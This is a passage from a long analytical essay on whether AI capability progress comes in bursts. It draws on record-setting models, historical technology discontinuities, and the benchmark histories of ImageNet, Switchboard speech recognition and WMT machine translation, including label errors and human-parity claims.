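3. Otherwise, the innovator makes an incremental attempt, which copies the best existing solution and draws a new quality for one component.
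4. If the new version of that component is better, the attempt sets a record, and later refinements move on to another component. If it is worse, the next refinement tries the same component again.

In an image-recognition system, for example, the components might be the training images, the network design and the training schedule. If researchers have tried nine versions of the training schedule, a tenth has a one-in-ten chance of being the best, because each of the ten is equally likely to be. After 99 versions, the next has a one-in-a-hundred chance. Once researchers find a better schedule, they move to a component that nobody has refined yet, and the next attempt has about an even chance of improving it.

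The same reasoning gives the distribution of waiting times. Suppose a task has had n attempts, the last Q of them since the latest record. For refinements to produce no record in the next w attempts, the best version of the current component must already be among the first Q of Q + w tries, which has a probability of Q ÷ (Q + w). For radical attempts, the best must be among the first n of n + w, which has a probability of n ÷ (n + w). Multiplying the two gives the chance that the wait W lasts at least w more attempts:

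P(W ≥ w) ≈ 1/(w/n + 1) × 1/(w/Q + 1)

The proportion of radical attempts doesn't appear in the formula because it affects past and future attempts equally. For a task with 1,000 attempts so far, the results are:

| Attempts since last record (Q) | Chance of waiting at least 100 more | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 10 attempts |
| 50 | 30% | 46 attempts |
| 100 | 45% | 84 attempts |
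| 500 | 76% | 281 attempts |

When the last record is recent, the median further wait for a new one is about as long as the time since that record. If all attempts were independent draws from the same pool, the chance of waiting at least 100 more attempts would be 91 percent in every row, however recent the last record was.

Yin and Wang also tested a prediction about who sets the records. In contests with hidden solutions, only the current leader can refine the best solution. The leaders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. This fits the model, but the same gap would appear if the leaders were more skilled.

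### Bursts of records or bursts of capability?

Because Yin and Wang count attempts instead of months, a run of records in their data is not necessarily a short period of time.

Krug's *Records in a changing world* reviews a model in which the number of independent attempts grows exponentially. If it doubles every year, about half of all attempts so far come from the latest year, so the chance that this year brings a new record settles at 50 percent. Records then keep coming at a constant rate per year, even though the number of attempts between them tends to grow.

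New records on AI benchmarks seem to come at fairly even intervals. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) analyzed 1,552 record improvements on 435 AI benchmarks up to November 2021. Judging by eye rather than with a formal test, Erdil and Sevilla found that the time between records was roughly constant or grew slowly. If researchers had made independent attempts at a constant rate, each gap would have been about 2.7 times as long as the one before. Records could still come in clusters while the average gap stayed steady, but the data show no sign that progress gradually came to a halt.

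Erdil and Sevilla mainly studied the size of improvements, which Yin and Wang leave out. They measured it in log odds, the unit used for capability in the previous section's logistic example, so a rise from 50 to 73 percent counts as much as one from 88 to 95 percent. Improvements became smaller as records accumulated. According to their fitted curve, the tenth improvement is typically about a quarter the size of the first.

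Improvements also varied widely in size around that trend. About one in 50 should be ten times as large as recent ones, which would mean about 30 in the whole dataset. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that sudden large gains are unlikely on any given benchmark but can't be ruled out. No benchmark in their data had more than 14 records, so they could not tell whether improvements shrink along a power law or an exponential curve.

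Erdil and Sevilla also inferred that AI benchmarks were far from saturation, because improvements were shrinking more slowly than in speedrunning, where players compete to finish video games in the shortest time. Ott and colleagues, who used the same website, found that a third of their curves had flattened early. The two results are compatible because Erdil and Sevilla looked only at improvements, so a benchmark added nothing more to their data once people stopped setting records on it.

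These studies support bursts in record-setting more strongly than bursts in capability. Even in Yin and Wang's model, the clusters of records consist of refinements, while the largest changes in score come from radical attempts, because Yin and Wang assume that radical attempts vary more than all the accumulated refinements combined. A run of records therefore suggests that another will follow soon, which matters for anyone preparing for a dangerous capability, but it doesn't suggest that the next one will be large.

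### Jumps in other technologies

AI benchmarks have short histories, but older technologies show how often large jumps happen over longer periods. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that AI Impacts classified as large and robust discontinuities. Four set records for sending something across the Atlantic: two telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight and the first intercontinental missile. The others were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War and a superconductor that works at an unusually high temperature.

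The flight shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. Ocean liners had been getting slowly faster for about 80 years. Airplanes had been improving since 1903, but their speed didn't count toward the Atlantic record until they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across. When one did in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. If the Wright brothers' first airplane could have crossed at its top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend, too little for AI Impacts to count as a substantial discontinuity. Benchmarks with all-or-nothing scoring can jump for the same reason.

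Large, robust discontinuities accounted for only 14 percent of a trend's total progress on average. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity of some size. Grace therefore suggests that a discontinuity makes further fast progress more likely, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

AI Impacts (2019) found at least one large, robust discontinuity in 32 percent of the trends it studied, but its choice of cases favored jumps. Its researchers asked for examples on social media, offered a bounty for them and searched image results for abrupt graphs. Still, some promising cases were not jumps. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, was only a few years ahead of its trend.

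Starting from a list compiled for another purpose can reduce this bias. Wikipedia's history of technology provides a fairly neutral sample of 50 technologies. A quick review of their histories suggests that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 may have had one and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the jumps look big. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, which is a guess, the share of technologies with a large, robust discontinuity would be 8 percent instead of 32 percent. Among technologies that had a big jump, the first came an average of 88 years after the technology began or after 1750, whichever was later, so the chance of a big jump was roughly 1 percent a year.

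These estimates depend on one person's reading, mostly of encyclopedia entries. They also count whole technologies, some as broad as robotics, while AI Impacts counts single measures. A broad technology has many measures that could jump, so the rate for any one of them may be lower still. AI as a whole is more like robotics, while a single benchmark is more like one of AI Impacts' measures.

M'Hamdi and Jeong's study of electronic components has the advantage of using calendar years and measuring the size of each gain. It found that 77.8 percent of rapid advances lasted a single year, but the sample was 63 episodes from 29 capabilities that the researchers picked by hand. The share stayed between 72 and 83 percent across a wide range of definitions of a rapid advance.

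If large gains are rare, most episodes will be short whether or not progress comes in bursts. In a wider set of 204 capabilities, a large gain occurred in 11 percent of yearly observations. If such gains occurred randomly at that rate, about 89 percent of episodes would last a single year, more than the 77.8 percent in the hand-picked set. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that establishing punctuated equilibrium would require a comparison with models of smooth progress and of rare events, which they did not make.

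They tested whether the timing of advances followed a pattern. In the wider set, a large gain became somewhat less likely as the time since the last one grew, which resembles the clustering that Yin and Wang found. But the effect was not significant given the number of tests they ran. When they compared advances only within eight-year blocks, to allow for slow changes in the overall rate, the effect was no stronger than expected by chance.

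## Did image recognition jump and then level off?

The best-known burst in AI happened on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people sorted into over 20,000 categories. From 2010 to 2017, researchers competed each year to build systems that could sort photographs into 1,000 of these categories, with about 1.2 million photographs for training. A system could guess five categories for each photograph, so naming other objects as well didn't count against it. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses matched the label.

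### The winning scores

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports the results up to 2014, and *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports the whole series. The last column of the table shows the results on a logarithmic scale, where each unit is a halving of the error.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Accuracy | Halvings of error since 2010 |
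|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | 71.8% | 0 |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 74.2% | 0.1 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 83.6% | 0.8 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 88.3% | 1.3 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 93.3% | 2.1 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% | 96.4% | 3.0 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0% | 97.0% | 3.2 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3% | 97.7% | 3.6 |

The first two winners used hand-designed visual features, such as the directions of edges in small patches, and trained a fairly simple classifier on them. AlexNet, from the University of Toronto, was a deep convolutional network, which learns its own features from the pixels. It had 60 million parameters and trained on graphics processors. A year later most entrants used such networks, and the winner averaged several of them. GoogLeNet made the network deeper and wider without much extra computation. ResNet added shortcuts between layers, which made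 far deeper networks trainable. The 2016 winner combined existing designs, and SENet added a small component that adjusts how much weight each feature gets.

Accuracy rose by 9.4 points in 2012 and by less than one point in each of the last two years. On the logarithmic scale, the steps in 2014 and 2015 were larger than the one in 2012. The error fell by 36 percent in 2012, by 43 percent in 2014 and by 47 percent in 2015. It halved about every 17 months between the 2011 and 2015 competitions, and about every three years after that. The percentage scale therefore exaggerates the slowdown, but progress also slowed on the logarithmic scale, though two years are too few to establish a new trend. Lack of interest is an unlikely cause, since the competition received more entries in 2016 than in any other year.

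By then the best systems had also passed the human score. One trained annotator had an error rate of 5.1 percent on 1,500 photographs, and another with less practice had a rate of 12 percent on a smaller sample. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that computers took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, then three more to reach the level of a trained person. The organizers retired the classification contest after 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

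### How far ahead of trend was AlexNet?

The runner-up in 2012 had an error of 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the 2011 winner, XRCE. XRCE entered again in 2012 and had an error of 27.1 percent. The organizers had changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and changed another 90 in 2012, so results from different years are not strictly comparable. But an easier test can't explain AlexNet's lead, because its rivals took the same test and did no better than the year before.

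AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* nevertheless concludes that AlexNet was not a discontinuity of more than ten years. The jump was worth three years of earlier progress in raw error, four in log error and six in the inverse of the error. In raw error, the calculation is:

(25.8 − 16.4) ÷ 2.4 − 1 ≈ 3 years

The weak point in this calculation is the earlier rate of progress, 2.4 points a year, which comes from only two results. If the 2011 winner had scored 27.3 percent instead of 25.8, the earlier rate would have been 0.9 points a year and the discontinuity 11 years, enough for AI Impacts to call it substantial. If the 2011 winner had scored 23.4 percent, the discontinuity would have been about six months. AI Impacts describes the shape of the trend before AlexNet as "entirely ambiguous" and uses a straight line for simplicity. The data therefore neither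 show a ten-year jump nor rule one out.

### The stall in object detection

Object detection offers further evidence on the years before deep learning. A detection system has to name each object and draw a box around it. The usual score, mean average precision, is out of 100. It rises as the system finds more of the objects and falls as it draws more false boxes. The standard test was PASCAL VOC, a competition with 20 kinds of object.

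Girshick, Donahue and colleagues wrote in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) that performance on PASCAL VOC had "plateaued". Progress was slow between 2010 and 2012, and the small gains came from combining existing systems or varying them slightly. The researchers had a reason to stress the stall because they were presenting a rival method, but they described the stall as generally acknowledged. The best earlier score on the 2010 version of the test was 40.4, far below the maximum, so progress had stagnated before the benchmark was saturated.

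Their system, R-CNN, raised that score to 53.7. It works in three steps:

1. An existing program proposes about 2,000 regions of the picture that might contain an object.
2. A convolutional network converts each region into a list of features.
3. A simple classifier for each kind of object scores those features.

An older system that used the same proposed regions but hand-designed features scored 35.1, so most of R-CNN's advantage probably came from the network. PASCAL VOC had too few labeled pictures to train a large network from scratch, so Girshick and colleagues first trained theirs on ImageNet. So the 2012 burst in classification led directly to one in detection about a year later.

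Detection kept improving in a harder contest with 200 kinds of object, which the ImageNet organizers started in 2013. The winning scores from 2013 to 2017 were 23, 44, 62, 66 and 73. Part of the gain from 23 to 44 came from more training data, but Russakovsky and colleagues estimate that each addition of data raised scores by only about one to four points. On identical data, one team's 2014 method beat its 2013 method by almost six points.

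### How much of the plateau comes from the labels?

Researchers still use ImageNet, but they now mostly report top-1 accuracy (one guess per photograph) on its 50,000 validation images. The best result rose from 56.5 percent with AlexNet to 82.9 percent in 2018 and just over 90 percent in 2022. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, and the best, EVA-02, scored 91.3 percent. That figure leaves out photographs that show none of the 1,000 categories, so the gain since 2022 may be even smaller than it looks.

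Volkov and colleagues also asked trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 photographs. About 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8 percent of photographs with no valid category. A third of the photographs showed objects from several categories, though only one category counted as correct. The organizers had earlier found wrong labels on about 0.3 percent of a sample of test photographs, but they found them by inspecting a system's mistakes, which misses any wrong label the system reproduces.

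To see what a leading model still got wrong, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, assembled a panel of five experts. They reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a Google model made on a subset of about 20,000 photographs, for which earlier experts had checked the answers of older models and recorded the valid ones. In one case the label was "dough" and the model's answer was "bagel", for a bagel that nobody had baked yet. The panel decided that 298 of the 676 were correct, unclear or the fault of the label. The model's error rate depends heavily on what counts as a mistake:

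| What counts as a mistake | Error |
|---|---|
| Any answer other than the original label | 10.5% |
| Any answer that earlier experts had not accepted | 3.7% |
| Any answer the panel still judged wrong | 2.1% |
| Only answers that a person would find obviously wrong | 0.9% |

The first figure is for the full validation set and the others are for the subset, so the comparison is approximate. Even so, most of the 10.5 percent comes from the labels and the rule that each photograph has only one correct answer. The obvious mistakes show that the model could still improve, but they are a small part of the measured error.

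A system can score higher than the share of correct labels if it learns to reproduce the wrong ones. The figures from Volkov and colleagues imply that EVA-02 gives the original label for at least a third of the photographs where that label is wrong and another category is right. The training labels may contain the same mistakes, or the categories may be easy to confuse. Relabeling therefore cost EVA-02 credit on some photographs and gained it credit on others, leaving its score almost unchanged. On photographs with a single valid category and a correct original label, it scored 96.9 percent.

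The new labels raised scores much more for general-purpose models that also handle text. GPT-5.4's score rose from 72.5 to 77.6 percent. In an earlier test on 625 categories, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) found that corrected labels cut EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o from about 14 points to eight. Near the top of the scale, the original ImageNet score partly measures how well a model has learned the labelers' habits.

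### Results on new photographs

Researchers may also have tuned their systems to the particular test photographs they had used for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by collecting 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period, using the original procedure. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96 to 90 percent. Recht and colleagues equate that drop with about five years of progress.

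The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new photographs than older models did, and the ranking hardly changed. If tuning to the old photographs had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most. From AlexNet to the best model of 2018, top-1 accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old photographs and by 28.2 on the new ones. The improvement was therefore real, although the scores depended on how people had selected the test images.

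Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder photographs, and they almost restored the original scores by keeping only the easiest candidate photographs. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes much of the drop to photographs with several valid labels.

### Did algorithms improve steadily?

A burst in scores could come from better algorithms or from more computing power. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much computing power it took to reach a fixed score. Matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, so the computation needed halved every 16 months on average. That average doesn't show whether the savings came evenly or in two or three jumps.

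Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated a faster rate, with the computation needed for a given score halving every nine months. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from four to 25 months. In their model, accuracy is the product of two logistic curves, one for training data and one for effective computing power, which they define as:

effective computing power = a + b × (year − 2012) + c × log(computing power)

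Here b is the yearly contribution of better algorithms. Because b is the same every year, fitting the model would give a steady rate even if the real gains had come in bursts. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge this and explain that they had too few results, mostly from later years, to estimate a separate rate for each year.

"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" attributes about 65 percent of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 to algorithms, but only 25 percent of the improvement between two later models, ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L. This suggests that computing power and data became relatively more important. It doesn't show that algorithmic progress slowed, because the paper's statistical model assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress. For the same reason, the paper's estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling computing power every nine months is compatible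 with either bursts or steady gains.

### Harder visual tests

Image recognition as a whole has not saturated, since models that score about 90 percent on ImageNet do much worse on harder versions of the same task. Volkov and colleagues cut the photographs into crops that each contain exactly one labeled object with most of its surroundings. EVA-02 scored 77.8 percent on these crops, and the best model tested, a version of SigLIP 2, scored 78.9 percent. When every object was cropped tightly, EVA-02 fell to 58.0 percent and the SigLIP 2 model to 71.4 percent. Since EVA-02 leads on ImageNet, the ImageNet ranking no longer reliably shows which model recognizes objects better.

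Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because a small object can be unrecognizable without its surroundings. There is no human score on the crops for comparison. The errors show room to improve, but because they come from a single date, they don't show whether progress is continuing or has stagnated.

Another way to make a harder test is to keep only the photographs that existing models get wrong. This also selects mislabeled photographs, because a model that recognizes one correctly is marked wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect on ImageNet's relabeled photographs. Of those that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 61 percent had a wrong label, compared with 11.1 percent overall. Another 26 percent had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11 percent were the kind a test designer wants, with a correct label and a single object that none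 of the models could name.

A system that recognized every object in such a collection would match at most about 39 percent of the labels, so a plateau near that score would mean the benchmark was saturated rather than that progress had stalled.

This problem affects some published tests more than others. ImageNet-Hard consists of photographs that an earlier model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops of each. Guo found that 32 percent of the photographs ImageNet-Hard took from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. Scoring against corrected labels changed the best model's accuracy on those photographs by only about one point, so wrong labels were not the main reason for its low score. For ImageNet-A, another test built from model failures, one annotator put the share of wrong labels at 10 percent, about the same as in ImageNet. After models had failed on the ImageNet-A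 photographs, people selected the clear ones that showed a single object.

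## Did speech recognition and machine translation follow the same course?

Neural networks took over speech recognition and machine translation within a few years of taking over image recognition. Companies later announced that machines had matched people at transcribing telephone conversations in 2016 and translating Chinese news in 2018. The histories are broadly similar, but progress in speech recognition was flat for much longer before neural networks arrived, and translation scores are harder to trust.

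### Telephone speech up to 2011

The best-known test of speech recognition uses Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls from the 1990s in which two strangers discuss an assigned topic. Most researchers use a set of calls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose in 2000. It also contains calls between friends and relatives, known as CallHome. The score is the word error rate:

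word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

If someone says "I read the paper on Monday" and the program writes "I red paper on a Monday", it gets one word wrong, leaves one out and adds one. That is three errors for six spoken words, an error rate of 50 percent. All errors count equally, so a wrong name raises the rate no more than a missing "the".

| Year | System | Word error rate on Switchboard calls |
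|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM (on earlier test calls) | 43% |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% |
| 2011 | Microsoft's first deep network | 16.1% |
| 2014 | IBM | 10.4% |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% |
| 2016 | IBM | 6.6% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% |
| 2017 | IBM | 5.5% |
| 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% |

The error rate more than halved in the five years to 2000, then fell by only a sixth in the next eleven.

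Recognizers of that period had two main parts. An acoustic model represented each speech sound in the language as a mixture of bell curves and compared each hundredth of a second of audio with those sounds. A language model used counts of short word sequences to estimate which words were likely to follow one another. In 2011 Microsoft replaced the bell curves with a deep neural network and left most of the recognizer as it was.

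The change produced the famous jump of 2011, cutting the error rate from 23.6 to 16.1 percent with the same 309 hours of training calls. But older recognizers trained on 2,000 hours of calls had already reached 17.1 percent, so the record improved by only one point. Most of the rise in the frontier curve came over the next five years.

### A forecast from the plateau

In May 2010, the writer Robert Fortner declared speech recognition dead in *Rest in Peas*. He put the best accuracy on conversational speech at 80 percent, unchanged since 2001, compared with up to 98 percent for people. He wrote that more text and faster computers had stopped helping. "Recognize speech" can sound just like "wreck a nice beach", and choosing between them requires an understanding of meaning that nobody knew how to build into a computer. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA had moved its funding elsewhere, and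 Microsoft had stopped aiming for human-level recognition. Fortner concluded that the approach of the previous two decades had reached a dead end and that computers would need artificial intelligence before they could understand speech.

Microsoft presented its network 15 months later, and within seven years the error rate was about a quarter of the one Fortner had called final. He was partly right about the old method, since progress resumed when researchers replaced a central part of it. But he was wrong to infer from the stall what the replacement would have to do. The networks had no hand-built knowledge of meaning and learned from the same kinds of recordings and text as before. More data helped them. When Xiong, Droppo and colleagues trained one network on 2,000 hours of calls instead of 300, its error rate fell from 7.7 to 6.6 percent (*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech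 Recognition*, 2016).

The plateau also appeared partly because the record was incomplete. Fortner dated NIST's last test of conversational speech to 2002, but NIST ran another in 2003 that included Switchboard calls. The human accuracy he used as a standard was also too high for this material. Professional transcribers got about 94 percent of the words right when Xiong and colleagues gave them the Switchboard test.

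The trade magazine Speech Technology called the essay "poorly informed". Its rebuttal, *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, compared Fortner to someone who declares aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't fly faster than 1,000 miles per hour. The comparison is a fair defense of the products of the time, but it doesn't address the claim that accuracy had stopped improving. Better evidence against Fortner already existed in a late 2009 result that anyone forecasting from the Switchboard curve alone would have missed. Researchers at the University of Toronto had used a deep network to set a record on TIMIT, a small test of recognizing individual speech sounds.

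### The parity claims of 2016 and 2017

Microsoft's claim of human parity rested on narrow margins. Xiong and colleagues reported that their system had an error rate of 5.8 percent on Switchboard, compared with 5.9 percent for professional transcribers, and 11.0 percent on CallHome, compared with 11.3 percent. The Switchboard test has about 21,000 words, so the system made about 20 fewer errors there.

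The human figures came from a commercial transcription service, where one person typed and another corrected, and neither knew the calls were a test. Earlier researchers had cited a human error rate of 4 percent, which Xiong and colleagues traced to a "personal communication" without supporting data. On a later NIST test, extremely careful transcribers had disagreed with one another on 4.1 to 4.5 percent of words, and quick ones on 9.6 percent. Microsoft had therefore matched ordinary professional work, a lower standard than the best people can do.

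In reply, IBM hired its own transcribers and got a different result. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) reported human error rates of 5.1 percent on Switchboard and 6.8 percent on CallHome, compared with 5.5 and 10.3 percent for IBM's system. IBM judged that parity was within reach on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome. The results differ partly because 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test also appear in the training recordings, and partly because nearly all the training calls are between strangers. Switchboard scores therefore overstated how well the systems would handle new voices and more casual talk.

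The gains after 2011, the steepest part of the speech curve, came from many refinements in quick succession rather than a single invention. In Microsoft's system, adjusting to each speaker's voice removed 5 to 8 percent of the errors, a new training objective removed another 7 to 10 percent, and neural language models removed about 20 percent. Combining several recognizers helped further. This pattern resembles Yin and Wang's model, where a success on one component opens the way to the next.

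### Speech after parity

By 2017 Switchboard could measure little further progress. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) corrected mistakes in the reference transcripts and changed some of the scoring rules, which lowered the record word error rate for a research system to 2.3 percent. Roughly half of the remaining error had come from the test, so results on Switchboard flattened because the benchmark was saturated.

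Speech recognition was still much less accurate for other speakers and languages. In 2020, three years after the parity claims, Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested five companies' recognizers on interviews with Americans. The average word error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Coverage of smaller languages has since grown quickly. In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, which transcribes more than 1,600 languages. For 78 percent of them, it gets fewer than 10 percent of characters wrong, which is a looser standard than getting fewer than 10 percent of words wrong.

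Recordings made outside the laboratory remain harder to translate than written text. WMT, the main yearly competition in machine translation, included short YouTube clips in 2025. Entrants received automatic transcripts from OpenAI's Whisper and could also use the original audio. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that speech was the hardest material overall, probably because of transcription errors. The top system for English to Italian scored 71.9 out of 100 on speech and 86.1 on news. For English to Egyptian Arabic, however, scores were higher for speech than for news.

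Human translators didn't have the same difficulty in 2026. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the ratings from that year's WMT, in which human translators averaged 83.4 on spoken material and 83.8 on everything else. A set of translations that Kanojia and colleagues assembled from several models' output averaged 69.2 on spoken material and 80.2 on the rest. The weak results on speech came mostly from smaller open models. Spoken documents scored 80.1 when the translation came from a GPT-5.5 or Gemini model and 52.5 when it came from an open translation model. These scores combine errors in hearing with errors in translating, so they are only indirect evidence about speech recognition.

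### How BLEU scores a translation

A spoken sentence has one correct transcript, apart from details, but a sentence can have many good translations. From 2002 on, most researchers scored translation systems with BLEU, which measures how closely the output matches a human reference translation:

BLEU = 100 × length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of words in the output that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for pairs of neighboring words, and so on up to p₄ for runs of four words. The length penalty lowers the score of output that is shorter than the reference.

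Suppose the reference is "The minister resigned on Monday after the vote". One program writes "The minister resigned on Monday before the vote", which gets the order of events wrong. Seven of its eight words match the reference, as do five of its seven pairs of consecutive words, three of its six runs of three and two of its five runs of four, which gives a BLEU score of 59. Another program writes "After the vote on Monday, the minister stepped down". This is a good translation, but it scores 0 because it shares no run of four words with the reference. Researchers calculate BLEU over a whole test set, where such accidents partly cancel out, but it still gives higher scores to translations that use the reference's wording.

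BLEU also has no meaningful top score, since a second professional translator would score far below 100. A flat BLEU curve could mean that systems have stopped improving, or that they are producing good translations that differ from the reference. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues warn in *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) that such measures agree less with human judgment as translations improve.

### From phrases to networks

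WMT began in 2006, when the leading systems were phrase-based. They cut a sentence into short pieces, looked up likely translations of each piece in a table learned from translated texts, and searched for the most probable order. A neural system feeds the whole sentence into a network, which then produces the translation one word or word fragment at a time.

Neural systems came to dominate WMT within two years, according to the textbook *Neural Machine Translation* (2020) by Philipp Koehn, who helped found WMT. Only one purely neural system entered in 2015, and it was competitive but generally behind older systems. In 2016 neural systems won for almost all language pairs, and by 2017 almost every entry was neural.

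The gain in BLEU was moderate. The University of Edinburgh ran its systems from successive years on the same English-to-German test. The best of its older systems scored 20.3 in 2013, 20.9 in 2014 and 22.0 in 2015, and its neural system scored 24.7 in 2016. By AI Impacts' measure, that is a discontinuity of about two years:

(24.7 − 22.0) ÷ 0.85 − 1 ≈ 2.2 years

In September 2016 Google described the neural system that would replace the phrase-based one in Google Translate. On the 2014 WMT test, it scored 41.2 for English to French, compared with 37.0 for the best phrase-based system. For English to German, it scored 26.3, compared with 20.7. Another group's neural system had already scored 40.4 for English to French, so Google raised that record by less than one point.

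Human ratings made the change look larger. According to *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), the new system made roughly 60 percent fewer errors than the phrase-based one on several popular language pairs. That figure comes from raters who scored translations from 0 to 6. From Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64. The gain was 0.57 points, which is less than a tenth of the scale but 60 percent of the distance to the human score:

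(4.26 − 3.69) ÷ (4.64 − 3.69) = 0.6

How close a system comes to a human translator matters more to users than the width of the rating scale, so the larger figure is more informative. But that figure depends on the quality of the human translations, and it would exaggerate progress if they were careless.

### The parity claim of 2018

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that it had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. Bilingual raters had scored translations of single sentences from the WMT 2017 test set, and the scores for Microsoft's system and for professional translators did not differ significantly.

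Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison the same year with professional translators as judges. On single sentences, the judges found the machine's version more accurate in 50 percent of cases and the human's in 41 percent, a gap that could be due to chance. When they saw whole articles, they chose the machine in 37 percent of cases and the human in 52 percent. A system that translates each sentence separately may call the same company by two names or lose track of who "she" refers to, and judges can't spot these errors when they see only one sentence.

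Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the Chinese sentences in the test were translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier to translate back into English. On sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's.

WMT has since changed its methods along these lines. In 2025 it gave entrants whole documents and used only texts first written in the source language. Microsoft's result was valid for the test it used, but that test left out much of what makes translation difficult.

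### Language models against human translators

Language models have since overtaken purpose-built translation systems, and human translations no longer reliably rank first. *REBEAL* (2026) reports that human reference translations ranked second, sixth, eighth and ninth in WMT's most detailed evaluations of 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of reference passages with at least one marked error ranged from 19 to 87 percent, depending on the language pair.

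The organizers of WMT deliberately made the 2025 test harder. They used a model to predict which documents would be difficult and kept those, and they chose opinion pieces over plain news reports in English. Even so, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs, while human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs that had them. In most pairs, raters marked the errors in each translation and scored it from 0 to 100:

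| From English into | Best machine score | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Czech | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 |

Kocmi and colleagues call the Maasai translations largely unusable, and systems often wrote Swahili instead. But a professional translator scored 9.6, which suggests that the references or the ratings were also at fault, and the Maasai raters agreed very little with one another. Icelandic is clearer evidence of a limit in the systems, because the human translation scored much higher than they did.

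Human wins and losses also depend on the raters. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) had highly skilled professionals mark errors in translations that WMT's raters had already checked. WMT's raters had found only 21 percent of the errors the professionals marked, while the professionals found 90 percent of those WMT's raters had marked. If raters miss most of the subtle errors, they can give translations of different quality the same score, which is enough to make scores at the top of the ranking bunch together.

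Automatic scores can mislead in the other direction. In 2025 a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic scores for all but one language pair but did considerably worse with human raters. Its developers had used two automatic scoring programs as a training signal, which probably taught it to produce translations that those programs score highly.

In the 2026 ratings, human translation from scratch had the highest average score, according to Kanojia and colleagues. They counted 48 systems and studied 16 language pairs, but human translators took part in only six of those pairs, so the averages don't cover the same texts. The rankings also depend heavily on how scores are averaged. Translators who corrected a machine's draft placed eighth if every passage counted equally and second if every document did. Each spoken clip counted as a document with only one passage, so speech made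 up about a fifth of the passages but two thirds of the documents in Kanojia and colleagues' results.

A different kind of test shows how much machine translation can still improve. Zouhar and colleagues invited volunteers to submit passages that a person could translate but that at least eight of ten leading systems got wrong. Each passage comes with rules that a correct translation must satisfy. In one, two new nurses share the men's world record over 100 meters, so the Czech word for "nurse" should be masculine, but the systems used the feminine form. On the 911 passages chosen for evaluation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied all the rules about 40 percent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about a third of the time, and Google Translate 1 to 4 percent of the time.

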